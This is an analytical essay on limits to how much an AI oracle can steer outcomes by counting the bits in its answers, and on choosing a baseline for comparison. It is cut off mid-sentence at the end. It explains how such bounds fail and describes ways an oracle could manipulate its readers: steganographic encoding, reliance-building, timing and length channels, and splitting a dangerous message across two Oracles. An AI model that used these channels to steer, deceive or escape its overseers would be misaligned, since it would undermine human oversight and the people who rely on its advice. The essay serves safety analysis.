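# Choosing the baseline in bit-counting bounds on AI steering

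## The bound on steering and the baseline it needs

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It controls no machinery, holds no money and sends nothing to other computers, so it affects the world only when people act on its answers. Researchers have long proposed oracles as a way to get useful work out of a system that nobody fully trusts, and still do. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives as a prominent example the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, a non-agentic design that combines a model of the world with a system for answering questions about it.

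Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through what it tells people. A skilful enough oracle might talk its supervisors into giving it more control, blackmail them, or give a harmless-looking answer that indirectly leads to its release. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that the usual reassurance, that people can ignore advice, is true of a single exchange, but that safety has to hold over a whole relationship, in which people may gradually stop checking.

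It is hard to make sure that an AI has good motives, because nobody can reliably infer them from its answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give the example of an ordinary-looking picture that secretly encodes a credit card number, where inspecting the picture alone cannot reveal the code. This motivates the search for limits that hold whatever the AI is trying to do and however clever it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke take this approach by treating their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and set on escaping, because an argument that holds in that case should also cover milder ones.

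Counting bits looks like a limit of this sort. An answer of k bits is a choice among 2^k possible messages, and choosing among them is all the AI can do. So, the argument goes, a k-bit answer can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2^k. One bit can at most double it, and ten bits can multiply it by at most about a thousand. An outsider could check such a limit from the answer's length, without understanding the system that wrote it. But the argument is missing a starting probability for this factor to multiply.

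### Eight sites

Suppose a committee has to choose one of eight sites for a new plant. It asks an AI which site to use, and the AI replies with only the name of one site. Somebody wants the plant at site 5, perhaps for bad reasons, and the worry is that the AI will steer the committee there.

The *message* is the answer the AI sends, chosen from a fixed set. Here the set has eight members, so the message is 3 bits long. The set must include everything the AI controls and the readers can notice. If the AI may also decline to answer, there are nine messages and the count rises to about 3.17 bits. If it can also choose when to reply, and the committee might infer something from a delay, the count rises again.

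The *target outcome*, written F, is the event whose probability the AI might raise. Here F is the event that the plant is built at site 5.

The *response table* lists the probability of F after each message in each state of the world. A state of the world is everything relevant that is already settled when the AI sends its message, such as the quality of the ground at each site or the temper of the committee's chair. The AI may know a great deal about the state or very little. In the example, F has probability 0.8 if the AI names site 5 and 0.02 if it names any other site, in every state. An AI that aims at F therefore names site 5, which gives F probability 0.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting questions of this kind to an oracle whose answers people will read, because the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely by naming it.

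The *baseline* is the situation we compare the AI's answer with, and the *baseline probability* is the probability of F in that situation. Often the baseline is another source of messages that sends each message with a known probability, and Q denotes that distribution. The baseline can also be a situation with no message, such as the committee getting no answer.

A bound on steering uses the baseline probability of F to set a *ceiling*, an upper limit on the probability of F once the AI is answering. A ceiling of 1 or more is uninformative, because no probability exceeds 1.

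### The inequality

Let A(m | s) be the probability that the AI sends message m when the state is s, and let Q(m | s) be the same thing for the baseline. The *largest ratio*, written L, is the greatest factor by which the AI makes any message likelier than the baseline does, in any state that can occur. So A(m | s) ≤ L × Q(m | s) for every m and s. Write w(s) for the probability of the state and r(m, s) for the entry in the response table. Then, summing over all states and messages,

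P(F under the AI) = Σ w(s) A(m | s) r(m, s) ≤ Σ w(s) L Q(m | s) r(m, s) = L × P(F under Q).

The proof uses only the definition of L and the fact that probabilities are never negative. It does not depend on the AI's goals. It does not depend on the AI's skill at persuasion either, because the table already includes how strongly each message sways the readers, and an AI of any ability can only pick from the messages in the table.

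The ratio has to hold within each state so that the bound covers an AI that knows something about the state. For example, a lock has eight equally likely codes, and F is the event that the lock opens when someone enters the message. A random message opens it with probability 1/8, while an AI that knows the code opens it every time. Over many such locks, the AI sends each of the eight messages equally often, as the random source does, so comparing only the overall frequencies would give a ratio of 1 and wrongly suggest that the AI had no influence. Within each state, the AI sends the right code with probability 1, and the random source sends it with probability 1/8. L is therefore 8, and the ceiling on the probability of F is 8 × 1/8 = 1, which the AI reaches.

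The factor L also cannot be improved without knowing more about the table. If F happens only at the message and state where the ratio is largest, its probability rises by a factor of exactly L. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove more generally that the largest ratio over single outcomes equals the largest ratio over events. They also prove that passing two distributions through the same fixed process cannot increase the largest ratio between them. Here the fixed process is the response table, which turns messages into plants. The base-2 logarithm of L is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, in bits. It measures the worst case over messages, whereas the more familiar Kullback-Leibler divergence takes an average.

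Others have used this elementary inequality for different purposes. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a generative model with a "safe" one that never saw a given copyrighted work. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the first model as under the second, then neither is any set of outputs, including the set of outputs close to the copyrighted work. The proof uses the same sum. Kalai and colleagues combine several models, some of them possibly malicious, so that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest few, where R is a number the operator sets. Their bound holds for every set of outputs at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand. Similarly, one value of L in the steering bound works for every F.

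If the committee had the full response table, it would not need a bound. It could look up the worst message in each state and compute the worst case directly, as with the 0.8 above. In practice, nobody has that table for a real committee and a real AI. But somebody may have a rough idea of how likely F is under some ordinary baseline, and the inequality turns that estimate into an upper bound on the worst case.

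### When message length limits the ratio

The length of the message enters the bound through Q. Suppose the baseline is uniform, so that it sends each of the 2^k messages with probability 1/2^k in every state. The AI sends each message with probability at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/(1/2^k) = 2^k, and L ≤ 2^k. This is the factor in the simple argument, and it is 8 for the eight sites.

The baseline does not have to be exactly uniform. If it gives every message, in every state, at least c times its uniform probability, for some c between 0 and 1, then Q is at least c/2^k, and the same division gives L ≤ 2^k/c. In bits, the limit grows from k to k + log2(1/c). With eight sites and c = 1/2, each site has a baseline probability of at least 1/16, so the factor is at most 16, which is one bit above the limit of 8 for a uniform baseline. With c = 1/10, the factor is at most 80.

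Without such a floor, message length alone doesn't bound the factor by which an AI can raise the probability of F. Suppose the answer is one bit, "yes" or "no", the baseline sends "yes" one time in a million, and F happens exactly when the answer is "yes". An AI that always sends "yes" uses a single bit to raise the probability of F from one in a million to 1, a factor of a million. If the baseline never sends "yes", the factor is infinite.

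Work on *quantilizers* has the same problem. A quantilizer is a proposed agent that takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might perform, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its largest ratio is at most 1/q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that expected costs are therefore at most 10 times those of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. This holds provided that no cost is negative. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails for any strategy that sometimes takes an action the base distribution never takes, and that the loss can then be arbitrarily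 large.

A quantilizer's factor of 10 or 100 holds however many actions there are to choose from, because its design keeps the agent close to the base distribution. A long message is therefore compatible with a small L if one can verify how the AI chooses. Counting bits is for cases where one can't verify this and has to assume that the AI will send whichever message suits it best.

An operator can always give any baseline a floor by changing it so that, with probability c, it picks a message uniformly at random. Every message then has at least c times its uniform probability. But the changed baseline is no longer quite the situation the operator wanted to compare with, and its probability of F may be higher.

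Even with a floor, the ceiling is useful only when the baseline probability is small. A factor of 8 gives a ceiling below 1 only if F's baseline probability is below 1/8. For a 20-bit message, the baseline must be below about one in a million. Twelve characters of text, at eight bits per character, make 96 bits and a factor of about 8 × 10^28. Few events that anybody worries about are improbable enough for the ceiling to stay below 1 after that multiplication. Kalai and colleagues attach the same condition to their bound, which is meaningful only if the safe models already produce unsafe outputs with probability far below 1/R.

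### Reading the baseline message

The same response table, r(m, s), appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound implicitly assumes that the committee reacts to a message such as "site 5" in the same way whether the baseline or the AI sent it.

A committee that knew the site had been drawn by lot would ignore the message and decide for itself. The entries of 0.8 and 0.02 apply only to a committee that thinks it is reading the AI's advice. To make the comparison the inequality needs, we have to imagine a clerk who secretly replaces the AI's message with another.

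So the committee's trust in the AI is part of the baseline. If its members would build wherever the AI told them to, they would also build wherever the clerk told them to. The bound limits what the AI adds by choosing one message over another, but not what changes when a committee that used to decide for itself starts taking advice from a machine. Someone worried mainly about that change will, with some reason, find the clerk an unsatisfying comparison.

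The response table also has to stay the same, but it may change with repeated use. Oberman models an adviser whose messages affect how much of its future advice people follow. A message that builds reliance earns the adviser slightly less approval now and more in later rounds. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser that maximises approval never builds reliance when sessions last fifteen rounds, but does when they last sixteen. A response table measured at the start of such a session could be badly wrong by the end.

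The inequality holds again if we treat everything the AI sends over the whole session as one long message, with a table that records the probability of F after each possible sequence. But the factors multiply. Two 3-bit answers make a 6-bit message and a factor of 64. Sixteen such answers make 48 bits and a factor of about 280 trillion, which makes the bound uninformative for almost any F. The bound is most useful for one short answer to one question, before the answers have changed the people who read them.

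### Eight times what?

The AI that aims at site 5 gets the plant built there with probability 0.8. If three bits can multiply a probability by at most eight, then the probability they multiplied was at least 0.1. Suppose a committee member says that site 5 had a chance of perhaps 0.05 before the AI was involved. Eight times 0.05 is 0.4, only half of the 0.8 the AI reached. Either the committee member is wrong about the 0.05, or the factor of eight does not apply to that probability.

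The phrase "before the AI came along" could refer to several baselines. One is what would have happened if the committee had received a randomly chosen site and taken it for the AI's advice. Another is what the committee would have decided with no answer, either by carrying on as it would have anyway or by making the best plan it could without the information. One could also compare the 0.8 with the result of an honest answer, or of the answer a human consultant would typically have given. So far, the factor of eight has been justified only for the random-site baseline.

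## A uniformly random message

Suppose the clerk draws one of the eight site names by lot and hands it to the committee as the AI's advice. One time in eight the name is site 5, and the committee builds there with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is one of the other seven names, and site 5 still gets the plant with probability 0.02. The baseline probability of F is

(0.8 + 7 × 0.02) / 8 = 0.94 / 8 = 0.1175.

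Eight times the baseline gives a ceiling of 0.94. The AI that aims at site 5 gets it chosen with probability 0.8, about 6.8 times the baseline, so the bound holds. The committee member's figure of 0.05 may be a good estimate of the chance that the committee would have chosen site 5 without the AI, but it is not the chance that the committee chooses site 5 after receiving a random name.

### The ceiling as a sum over messages

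Under a uniform baseline, the probability of F is the average of its chances after each message. The bound then multiplies that average by the number of messages, which turns it back into a total:

ceiling = 2^k × (1/2^k) × Σ r(m) = Σ r(m).

Here r(m) is the chance of F after message m, averaged over the states of the world. For the eight sites, the sum is 0.8 + 7 × 0.02 = 0.94, as above.

A sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term, so the ceiling can never be lower than the chance of F after the worst message. In the example, the seven messages that this AI never sends make the ceiling 0.14 higher than that chance. Someone who already knew all eight chances, and knew that they were the same in every state, would get a tighter bound by taking the largest than by adding them up.

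Adding up r(m) over all messages is useful when the AI knows something about the state that the people checking it don't. Suppose a key consists of 50 random bits. A reader gets a 20-bit message and then has one try at the key, and F is the event that the try succeeds. After any fixed message m, the chance r(m) is 2^-50, because the message and the guess are independent of the key. But an AI that knows the key can send the first 20 bits and leave the reader to guess the other 30, which raises the chance to 2^-30, or about one in a billion. The largest single r(m) is therefore far too low to bound this AI's chance of success, while the sum over all 2^20 messages is exactly 2^-30.

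In the key example, we can find the baseline without examining a million messages, because whoever made the key chose it at random, so every message is equally likely to match it. The bound is practical only when the baseline can be found without going through all the messages. Anyone who had to go through them all could look for the dangerous ones directly and would not need the bound.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give such a shortcut for statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They study analysts who reuse the same data, so that earlier results suggest later hypotheses and the data seem to confirm patterns that aren't there. They treat the earlier results as a k-bit message about the dataset. If, for each fixed message, the later analysis goes wrong on at most a fraction β of possible datasets, then it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k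 × β when the message comes from the data. The proof is the same addition over messages, with the dataset as the state of the world.

In data analysis, standard theorems give β, the probability of a bad result under the baseline, without anyone inspecting the messages, and β shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. With 10,000 independent data points between 0 and 1, the chance that their average comes out too high by 0.05 is below 2 × 10^-22. Multiplying by 2^20 to allow for 20 bits raises that bound to only about 2 × 10^-16. An analyst can therefore allow for more bits by collecting more data, but there is no comparable theorem about committees.

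Symmetry gives the committee's baseline. If the committee treats all eight names alike, a random name gives every site the same chance, so site 5 gets one eighth of the chance that the plant is built at all. Multiplying by eight gives a ceiling equal to the chance that the committee builds anywhere, which is correct but doesn't reassure someone worried about site 5 in particular.

### Measuring the baseline by experiment

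Without a shortcut, one could try to measure the baseline by giving random messages to many committees and counting how often F happens. If F has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in N trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So N trials without an occurrence put p below about 3/N at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

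A 10-bit message has 1,024 possible values, so a ceiling of 1% requires a baseline probability below 0.01/1,024, or about one in 100,000. Setting 3/N equal to 0.01/1,024 gives N = 307,200.

Random sampling requires about 307,000 trials, enough to try each of the 1,024 messages 300 times. Showing that a single message leads to F less than 1% of the time also takes 300 trials, so random sampling takes no fewer trials than testing every message separately. This is true for any k, because the number of trials per message is 3 divided by the desired ceiling. At 20 bits, a 1% ceiling takes about 315 million trials.

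Unlike separate tests of each message, the pooled trials limit the sum of the messages' chances of leading to F, so the limit also covers an AI that knows the state. But the limit holds only at 95% confidence. If one of the 1,024 messages led to F one time in a hundred and the rest never did, F would occur about three times on average in the 307,200 trials, and in one such experiment in twenty it would not occur at all.

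The experiment would also require every committee to believe that it is reading the AI's advice, since the response table describes readers who believe that. A committee that has received a few random answers may stop believing it, so each trial needs a new committee. If F is a disaster, each trial risks causing it. Even a successful experiment's results would go out of date as people came to rely on the AI. In Oberman's model, an influence bound certified once at deployment limits the loss no better than the trivial ceiling does.

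People who test language models also have too few trials, although each trial takes far less effort. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an event is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n almost always contains no examples, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and treats plain random sampling as infeasible throughout that range. It instead uses the model's internal activations, which a committee doesn't have.

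In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare a model's extreme responses are using only prompts and responses. They draw random prompts, keep those whose responses score worst on some measure, such as excessive length, and sample more prompts near the ones they kept. They repeat this to reach more extreme cases, then multiply the fractions kept at each step to estimate how rare those cases are. If each step keeps a tenth, four steps reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

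Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts cover up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. If the same method worked on committees, about 300 trials might be enough, instead of 307,000.

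Both methods assume that ordinary cases provide some information about the dangerous ones. Sampling near the worst prompts works if a slightly bad prompt is close to a very bad one, and extrapolation works if the extremes follow the trend. This is plausible for overlong responses, but much less so for a message that works like a password, where one message out of 1,024 brings about F and the rest have no effect on it. An AI looking for the worst message would choose that one. These methods can therefore give a useful estimate of the baseline probability, but a ceiling built on that estimate depends on their assumptions about the response table, and the bound was meant to avoid assumptions about what a clever AI might find.

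### The same answers in a different code

Suppose an engineer sends the site names in 4 bits, which gives sixteen codewords for eight sites. The engineer assigns one codeword to site 5 and shares the other fifteen among the remaining seven sites. The committee sees only the decoded name, so it behaves as before.

The sum now has one term of 0.8 and fifteen of 0.02, which raises the ceiling from 0.94 to 1.10. A ceiling above 1 is uninformative, even though the AI's maximum probability of getting site 5 chosen is still 0.8.

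Other codes move the ceiling further. If nine of the sixteen codewords stand for site 5 and each other site has one, the sum is 9 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.02 = 7.34. Someone who knew that site 5 has the same 0.02 under each of the other seven names could instead lower the ceiling by counting those names as a single message, "some other site". That leaves two messages and a ceiling of 0.82.

| How the messages are counted | Number of messages | Baseline probability of F | Ceiling | What the AI can reach |
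|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Site 5" and "some other site" | 2 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| One codeword per site | 8 | 0.1175 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| One codeword for site 5, fifteen for the rest | 16 | 0.069 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| Nine codewords for site 5, seven for the rest | 16 | 0.459 | 7.34 | 0.8 |

All four ceilings are valid, since none is below 0.8. They differ because "uniformly random" means uniform over some list, and somebody has to choose the list. Duplicate codewords can only raise the sum or leave it the same, so the operator should use as few as possible. The operator can remove exact duplicates without knowing anything about the committee, but grouping seven different names together requires knowing how the committee reacts to each of them. The grouping also works for only one target outcome, so somebody worried about site 3 would need a different one.

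The same choice arises wherever people measure influence against chance. *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay on quantifying the ability to bring about preferred outcomes, counts bits by how improbable an equally good outcome would be under random selection from a space, "or measure on the space". A different measure gives a different number of bits. Similarly, Eshra and colleagues generate their random prompts with an auxiliary language model, and changing that model changes the estimated risk. They therefore advise reading their probabilities as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A certificate based on a random message needs the same caution and should state the list from which the message was drawn.

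### Why long text defeats the bound

Most people who consult an AI want sentences, which language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token answer is one of 10^500 possible texts, or about 1,660 bits. The ceiling is below 1 only if the baseline probability of F is below 10^-500.

Almost all of those texts are gibberish. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a book whose letters would have to be randomly reordered far more than a trillion times before they formed a play as good as Shakespeare's. So the baseline probability of F is, for practical purposes, the chance that F happens when a committee asks for advice and receives a hundred random word fragments. The members might report a fault and choose a site themselves. Even if F then has only a one-in-a-billion chance, the ceiling is 10^491.

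An experiment would not help either, because no feasible number of random texts would include a readable paragraph. The trials would measure how people respond to gibberish, not to advice.

One could filter out the gibberish and draw at random from what is left. Suppose only ten of the 100,000 tokens make sense, on average, at each point in the text. That still leaves 10^100 sensible answers, or about 332 bits. The bound is useful for answers picked from a menu, but not for a paragraph of free text.

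### Counting refusals, timing and length

Anything else the committee can notice, such as a refusal or a delay, also adds terms to the sum. If the committee builds at site 5 with probability 0.05 after a refusal, counting the refusal as a ninth message raises the ceiling from 0.94 to 0.99.

Now suppose the answer can arrive in the morning or the afternoon. There are then eighteen messages, because each of the nine can come at either time. If the committee ignores the time, every chance appears twice in the sum and the ceiling doubles to 1.98. These are duplicate codewords again, but here the operator can't delete them without ruling out that somebody reads meaning into a late answer.

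Letting an AI choose the length of its message also increases the number of messages it can send. An AI that may send any string from one to ten bits long has 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 possible messages, nearly twice as many as one that must always send ten bits. Length can even carry all the information. If an answer consists only of dots, and the AI may choose any number of them from 1 to 1,024, the answer can carry 10 bits.

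Haider, Khan and van Dijk (2017) give an example of this in *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations*. *Oblivious RAM* disguises which memory addresses a program uses, so that someone watching the memory learns nothing from them. The standard definition requires two sequences of memory accesses to look alike only when their lengths follow the same distribution. The paper constructs a deliberately "bogus" scheme that pads each sequence until its length is a number identifying the original. The scheme satisfies the definition because no two different sequences have the same length, yet an observer can recover the original sequence by counting the accesses.

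They also describe how closing one channel can open another. If a processor accesses memory at regular intervals, the timing of each access reveals nothing, but the total running time still leaks information. Removing that leak completely is hard without losing performance, so designers may settle for limiting it to a few bits. An oracle's operator has an easier job, since a committee can usually wait. The operator can release every answer at a fixed hour, pad it to a fixed length and include "no answer" on the menu. The committee then sees only which item was chosen, and the operator can count the items.

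### Several answers

The factors for successive answers multiply even when people choose each question based on earlier answers. With n answers of k bits each, a source of independent, uniformly random messages sends any given sequence with probability 1/2^(nk), whatever people ask. The AI sends it with probability at most 1, so the ratio of the AI's probability to the random source's is at most 2^(nk). Dwork and colleagues obtain the same product for a chain of data analyses in which each analysis may depend on earlier results.

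This can loosen the ceiling when people take sensible precautions. Suppose the committee asks its question twice, and builds at site 5 with probability 0.8 if both answers name that site and 0.02 otherwise. There are 64 possible pairs of answers, so the sum is 0.8 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.06. A ceiling above 1 is useless, yet the AI can still reach only 0.8, by naming site 5 both times.

The factors multiply only when several answers can affect the same event. Suppose ten committees each receive one 3-bit answer about their own plant and never communicate. If each committee's baseline probability of picking a bad site is 0.001, the answer can raise it to at most 0.008. The chance that at least one committee picks a bad site is at most ten times that, or 0.08. If one committee received all ten answers, the factor would be 2^30, or about a billion.

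The count also stays small if the session ends as soon as the AI gives too many unexpected answers. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in their SparseValidate algorithm, which checks an analyst's yes-or-no claims against a reserved dataset. If nearly all of the checks come out as expected, a short description is enough to reproduce the whole record. For example, an oracle's session might allow up to 100 yes-or-no answers but end at the second "no". One possible record is all "yes", 100 contain a single "no", and 4,950 end at a second "no", for a total of 5,051 records, or about 12.3 bits instead of 100. This rule suits questions such as "does this component pass inspection?", where "yes" is the normal answer and repeated "no" answers would be a reason to stop anyway.

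Keeping sessions short also helps because, in Oberman's model, resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage people to rely on it. The resets don't restore what people have already lost.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The best-known proposal for keeping an oracle's answers short is Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth Oracle*, which must choose its answer from a fixed list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Its safety is supposed to come from the designers having made sure that no answer on the list could lead to the Oracle's escape, rather than from the counting argument, which the proposal seems to apply.

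This limits each entry in the response table. If every answer on the list leaves F with a probability of at most 1% in every state, then an AI choosing from the list can't raise the probability of F above 1%, however long the list is. A short list helps only because people can check it.

The two sources of safety are harder to separate when the checking is less thorough. Suppose the designers have checked 32 answers and found that each leads to F at most 1% of the time, averaged over circumstances they can't observe. An AI that can observe those circumstances might pick whichever answer is dangerous in them. If the 32 answers are dangerous in different circumstances, the AI can bring about F up to 32% of the time. The sum over messages then applies again, so the length of the list matters.

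Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way to draw up a list without reading every answer on it. The designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only shorter messages. This does use length, but it depends on a judgement about what short messages can do to their readers. That judgement may be reasonable for escape from confinement, since it is hard to see how a bare "yes" would persuade anyone to release an AI. It fails for the plant, because three bits are enough to name site 5.

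They therefore restrict the questions as well as the answers. Their list includes a blank answer, which stands for no output. They call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether the Oracle gives that answer or the blank one. A question about which site the committee will choose fails this test, because the Oracle can make "site 5" correct by giving it as the answer.

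A random choice can serve as the baseline for questions without an obvious right answer. *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives the example of a funder with a million AI safety projects to choose from. The funder asks the oracle to name one team, picks another at random, and rewards the oracle if its team has done better after a year. A choice among a million projects is a 20-bit message, so under the counting argument alone, the oracle's choice could make a bad outcome up to about a million times as likely. If the scheme is safe, it must be because none of the million projects would be dangerous to fund.

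A list of safe answers can also become unsafe when people use it twice. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They are tempted to ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and a second Oracle for the other 5. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but together they form one of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked, and the Oracles may each deliver part of a dangerous one.

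Their remedy is to split a question only where people can verify each part independently. They would reward the first Oracle for its part and shut it down before consulting the next. They also want each Oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer, so that it has no reason to use that answer to set up a later one. These precautions remove the motive for combining answers, but they don't reduce the number of combinations, because the readers still see both halves. They therefore depend on the Oracle wanting what its designers intended, an assumption that wasn't necessary for the counting argument.

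### The effect of receiving an answer at all

The clerk still hands over a message, and sometimes receiving any message causes the harm. Suppose F is now the event that the committee dismisses its geologist because it has an AI to ask. The committee does this with probability 0.9, whichever site name it receives. The random baseline is then 0.9, and the AI can't raise the probability of F above that, so its choice of message contributes nothing. But the geologist might have kept the job if the committee had received no answers.

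In the original example too, the bound misses harm caused by the random message itself. The clerk's random names give site 5 a probability of 0.1175, but the committee might never have considered the site if nobody had named it. Random advice can harm people who trust it, unlike the random behaviour that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats as safe. The baseline already includes any such harm, so detecting it requires comparing the AI's answer with no answer.

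## No answer, with people acting as they would have anyway

Suppose the committee dismisses its geologist with probability 0.9 after the AI gives it any site name, but would have done so with probability 0.05 if nobody had offered it an AI. A baseline of random names misses this change because a random name also leads to dismissal with probability 0.9. To detect the change, we have to compare what the committee does after the AI's answer with its *default behaviour*, which is what people would do if they received no answer.

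Most people who ask what difference an AI made probably have this comparison in mind. It is also an old way of defining power. Oberman cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1957 that one person's power over another lies in making the other act differently from how they would have anyway. The comparison is easier to set up than the clerk's substitution, because an experimenter can leave some committees without an AI and doesn't have to deceive anybody. If F is rare, though, the experiment still needs a very large number of committees.

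Default behaviour includes whatever people would have done to inform themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice of known reliability and then decides how much further to investigate. They judge the advice by the quality of the final decision, leaving out the resources spent investigating. If the world has only two possible states, advice never makes decisions worse on average, but with three states it can. In their example, a doctor considers a treatment that helps severely ill patients a lot, helps low-risk patients a little and harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests they would otherwise have ordered, and the loss from the missing tests can outweigh the gain from the advice. So even honest advice can make a bad decision more likely than it was by default.

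### Why message length does not limit the factor

If the committee member is right that site 5 had a 0.05 chance of being chosen without the AI, then an AI that raises it to 0.8 with a 3-bit answer has multiplied it by 16, or 4 bits. If site 5 were instead a remote spot that an unadvised committee would choose with probability 0.001, raising that to 0.8 with the same answer would multiply it by 800, or about 9.6 bits. The factor grows without limit as the default probability approaches zero.

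We can split the factor of 800 into two steps. Replacing no answer with a random name raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1175, a factor of 117.5. Replacing the random name with the AI's choice raises it from 0.1175 to 0.8, a factor of about 6.8. Counting bits limits only the second factor. The first comes from the committee's willingness to build where a machine tells it to, which does not depend on the length of the message.

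A message with no content can have an unlimited effect. Suppose the committee has already settled on site 5, but its rules forbid it to build until it has consulted an AI. The AI can send only one message, "received". With only one possible message, the AI sends 0 bits, so the counting argument would limit any increase in the probability of F to a factor of 2^0 = 1. But the probability of F is 0 without the message and 1 with it.

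The proof fails here because the baseline and the AI no longer share the same set of messages. Adding "nothing arrives" to the response table as a ninth entry wouldn't fix this. The baseline would then give every site name probability zero, so the largest ratio would be infinite and the ceiling useless.

### Never asked, refused or lost

"No answer" can mean that the committee never asked the AI, that the AI refused to answer, or that the answer got lost. People may behave differently in each case.

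A refusal is a message, because the AI can choose when to send it and the committee can draw conclusions from it. In the earlier example, the committee builds at site 5 with probability 0.05 after a refusal, perhaps because it suspects that the obvious sites have problems. If a committee that never asked would build there with probability 0.001, the refusal alone has multiplied the probability by 50. An operator who takes the refusal as the baseline would report that naming site 5 multiplies the probability by 16, although using the AI multiplies it by 800 overall.

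In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people treat a refusal as if no AI were involved. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. Each clinician completed three cases without AI and then six with it. For one group, the AI hid the predictions most likely to mislead and showed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

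For conditions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time when working without AI and 42% of the time after the AI deferred. The rate of unneeded treatment barely changed, at 40% and 41%. The AI still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the one it deferred on, so a complete refusal might have a different effect. Failures to give a needed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to compare the groups reliably.

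Losing access to an AI's answers also differs from never having asked for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people fraction problems and an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. These people solved 57% of the next three problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. The screening may have left more weak participants in the AI group, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

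Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual Oracle* is designed so that a random event occasionally hides its answer from everyone. When that happens, an automatic system later rewards the Oracle according to how well it predicted what happened. The Oracle earns nothing when people read the answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second Oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first Oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the system's planning model.

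The warning applies to a measured baseline too. A committee whose answer goes missing will probably ask again or ask a different AI, and then we learn little from its decision about how it would act without advice. To measure the whole effect of using an AI, we need committees that never asked one and had no substitute. A certificate therefore has to state which kind of "no answer" it uses and what people could do next.

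### Default behaviour that includes random messages

Bit-counting works again if people would sometimes act on a random message anyway. Suppose that, without the AI, there is a probability c that the committee receives a randomly drawn message and treats it exactly as it would treat the AI's. The default probability of F is then at least c times its probability under a random message. The AI can reach at most 2^k times the probability under a random message, so

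P(F under the AI) ≤ 2^k × P(F under a random message) ≤ (2^k / c) × P(F by default).

Suppose an agency already settles one siting decision in ten by lottery, and its staff follow the lottery as faithfully as they would follow an AI. Then c is 0.1 and the factor for a 3-bit answer is at most 80. If the default probability of F is 0.002, the ceiling is 0.16.

The committee in the main example can't be using random names that often. It builds at site 5 with probability 0.1175 after a random name but only 0.001 by default, so c is at most 0.001/0.1175, or about 0.0085. With c at that maximum, the factor is 940 and the repaired ceiling is 0.94, the same as the ceiling for the random-message baseline. The repaired ceiling can never be lower than the random-message ceiling, so it helps only someone who knows c and the default probability but can't estimate what a random message would do.

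Few organisations behave like the agency with the lottery, and an operator who imitated it would be changing the baseline.

### A limit on the increase

A different kind of limit does hold for this baseline. It caps how much an answer can add to the probability of F, not how many times it can multiply it. In Oberman's model, people do what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. Let p be the default probability of F, and d its probability when people follow the advice. Then

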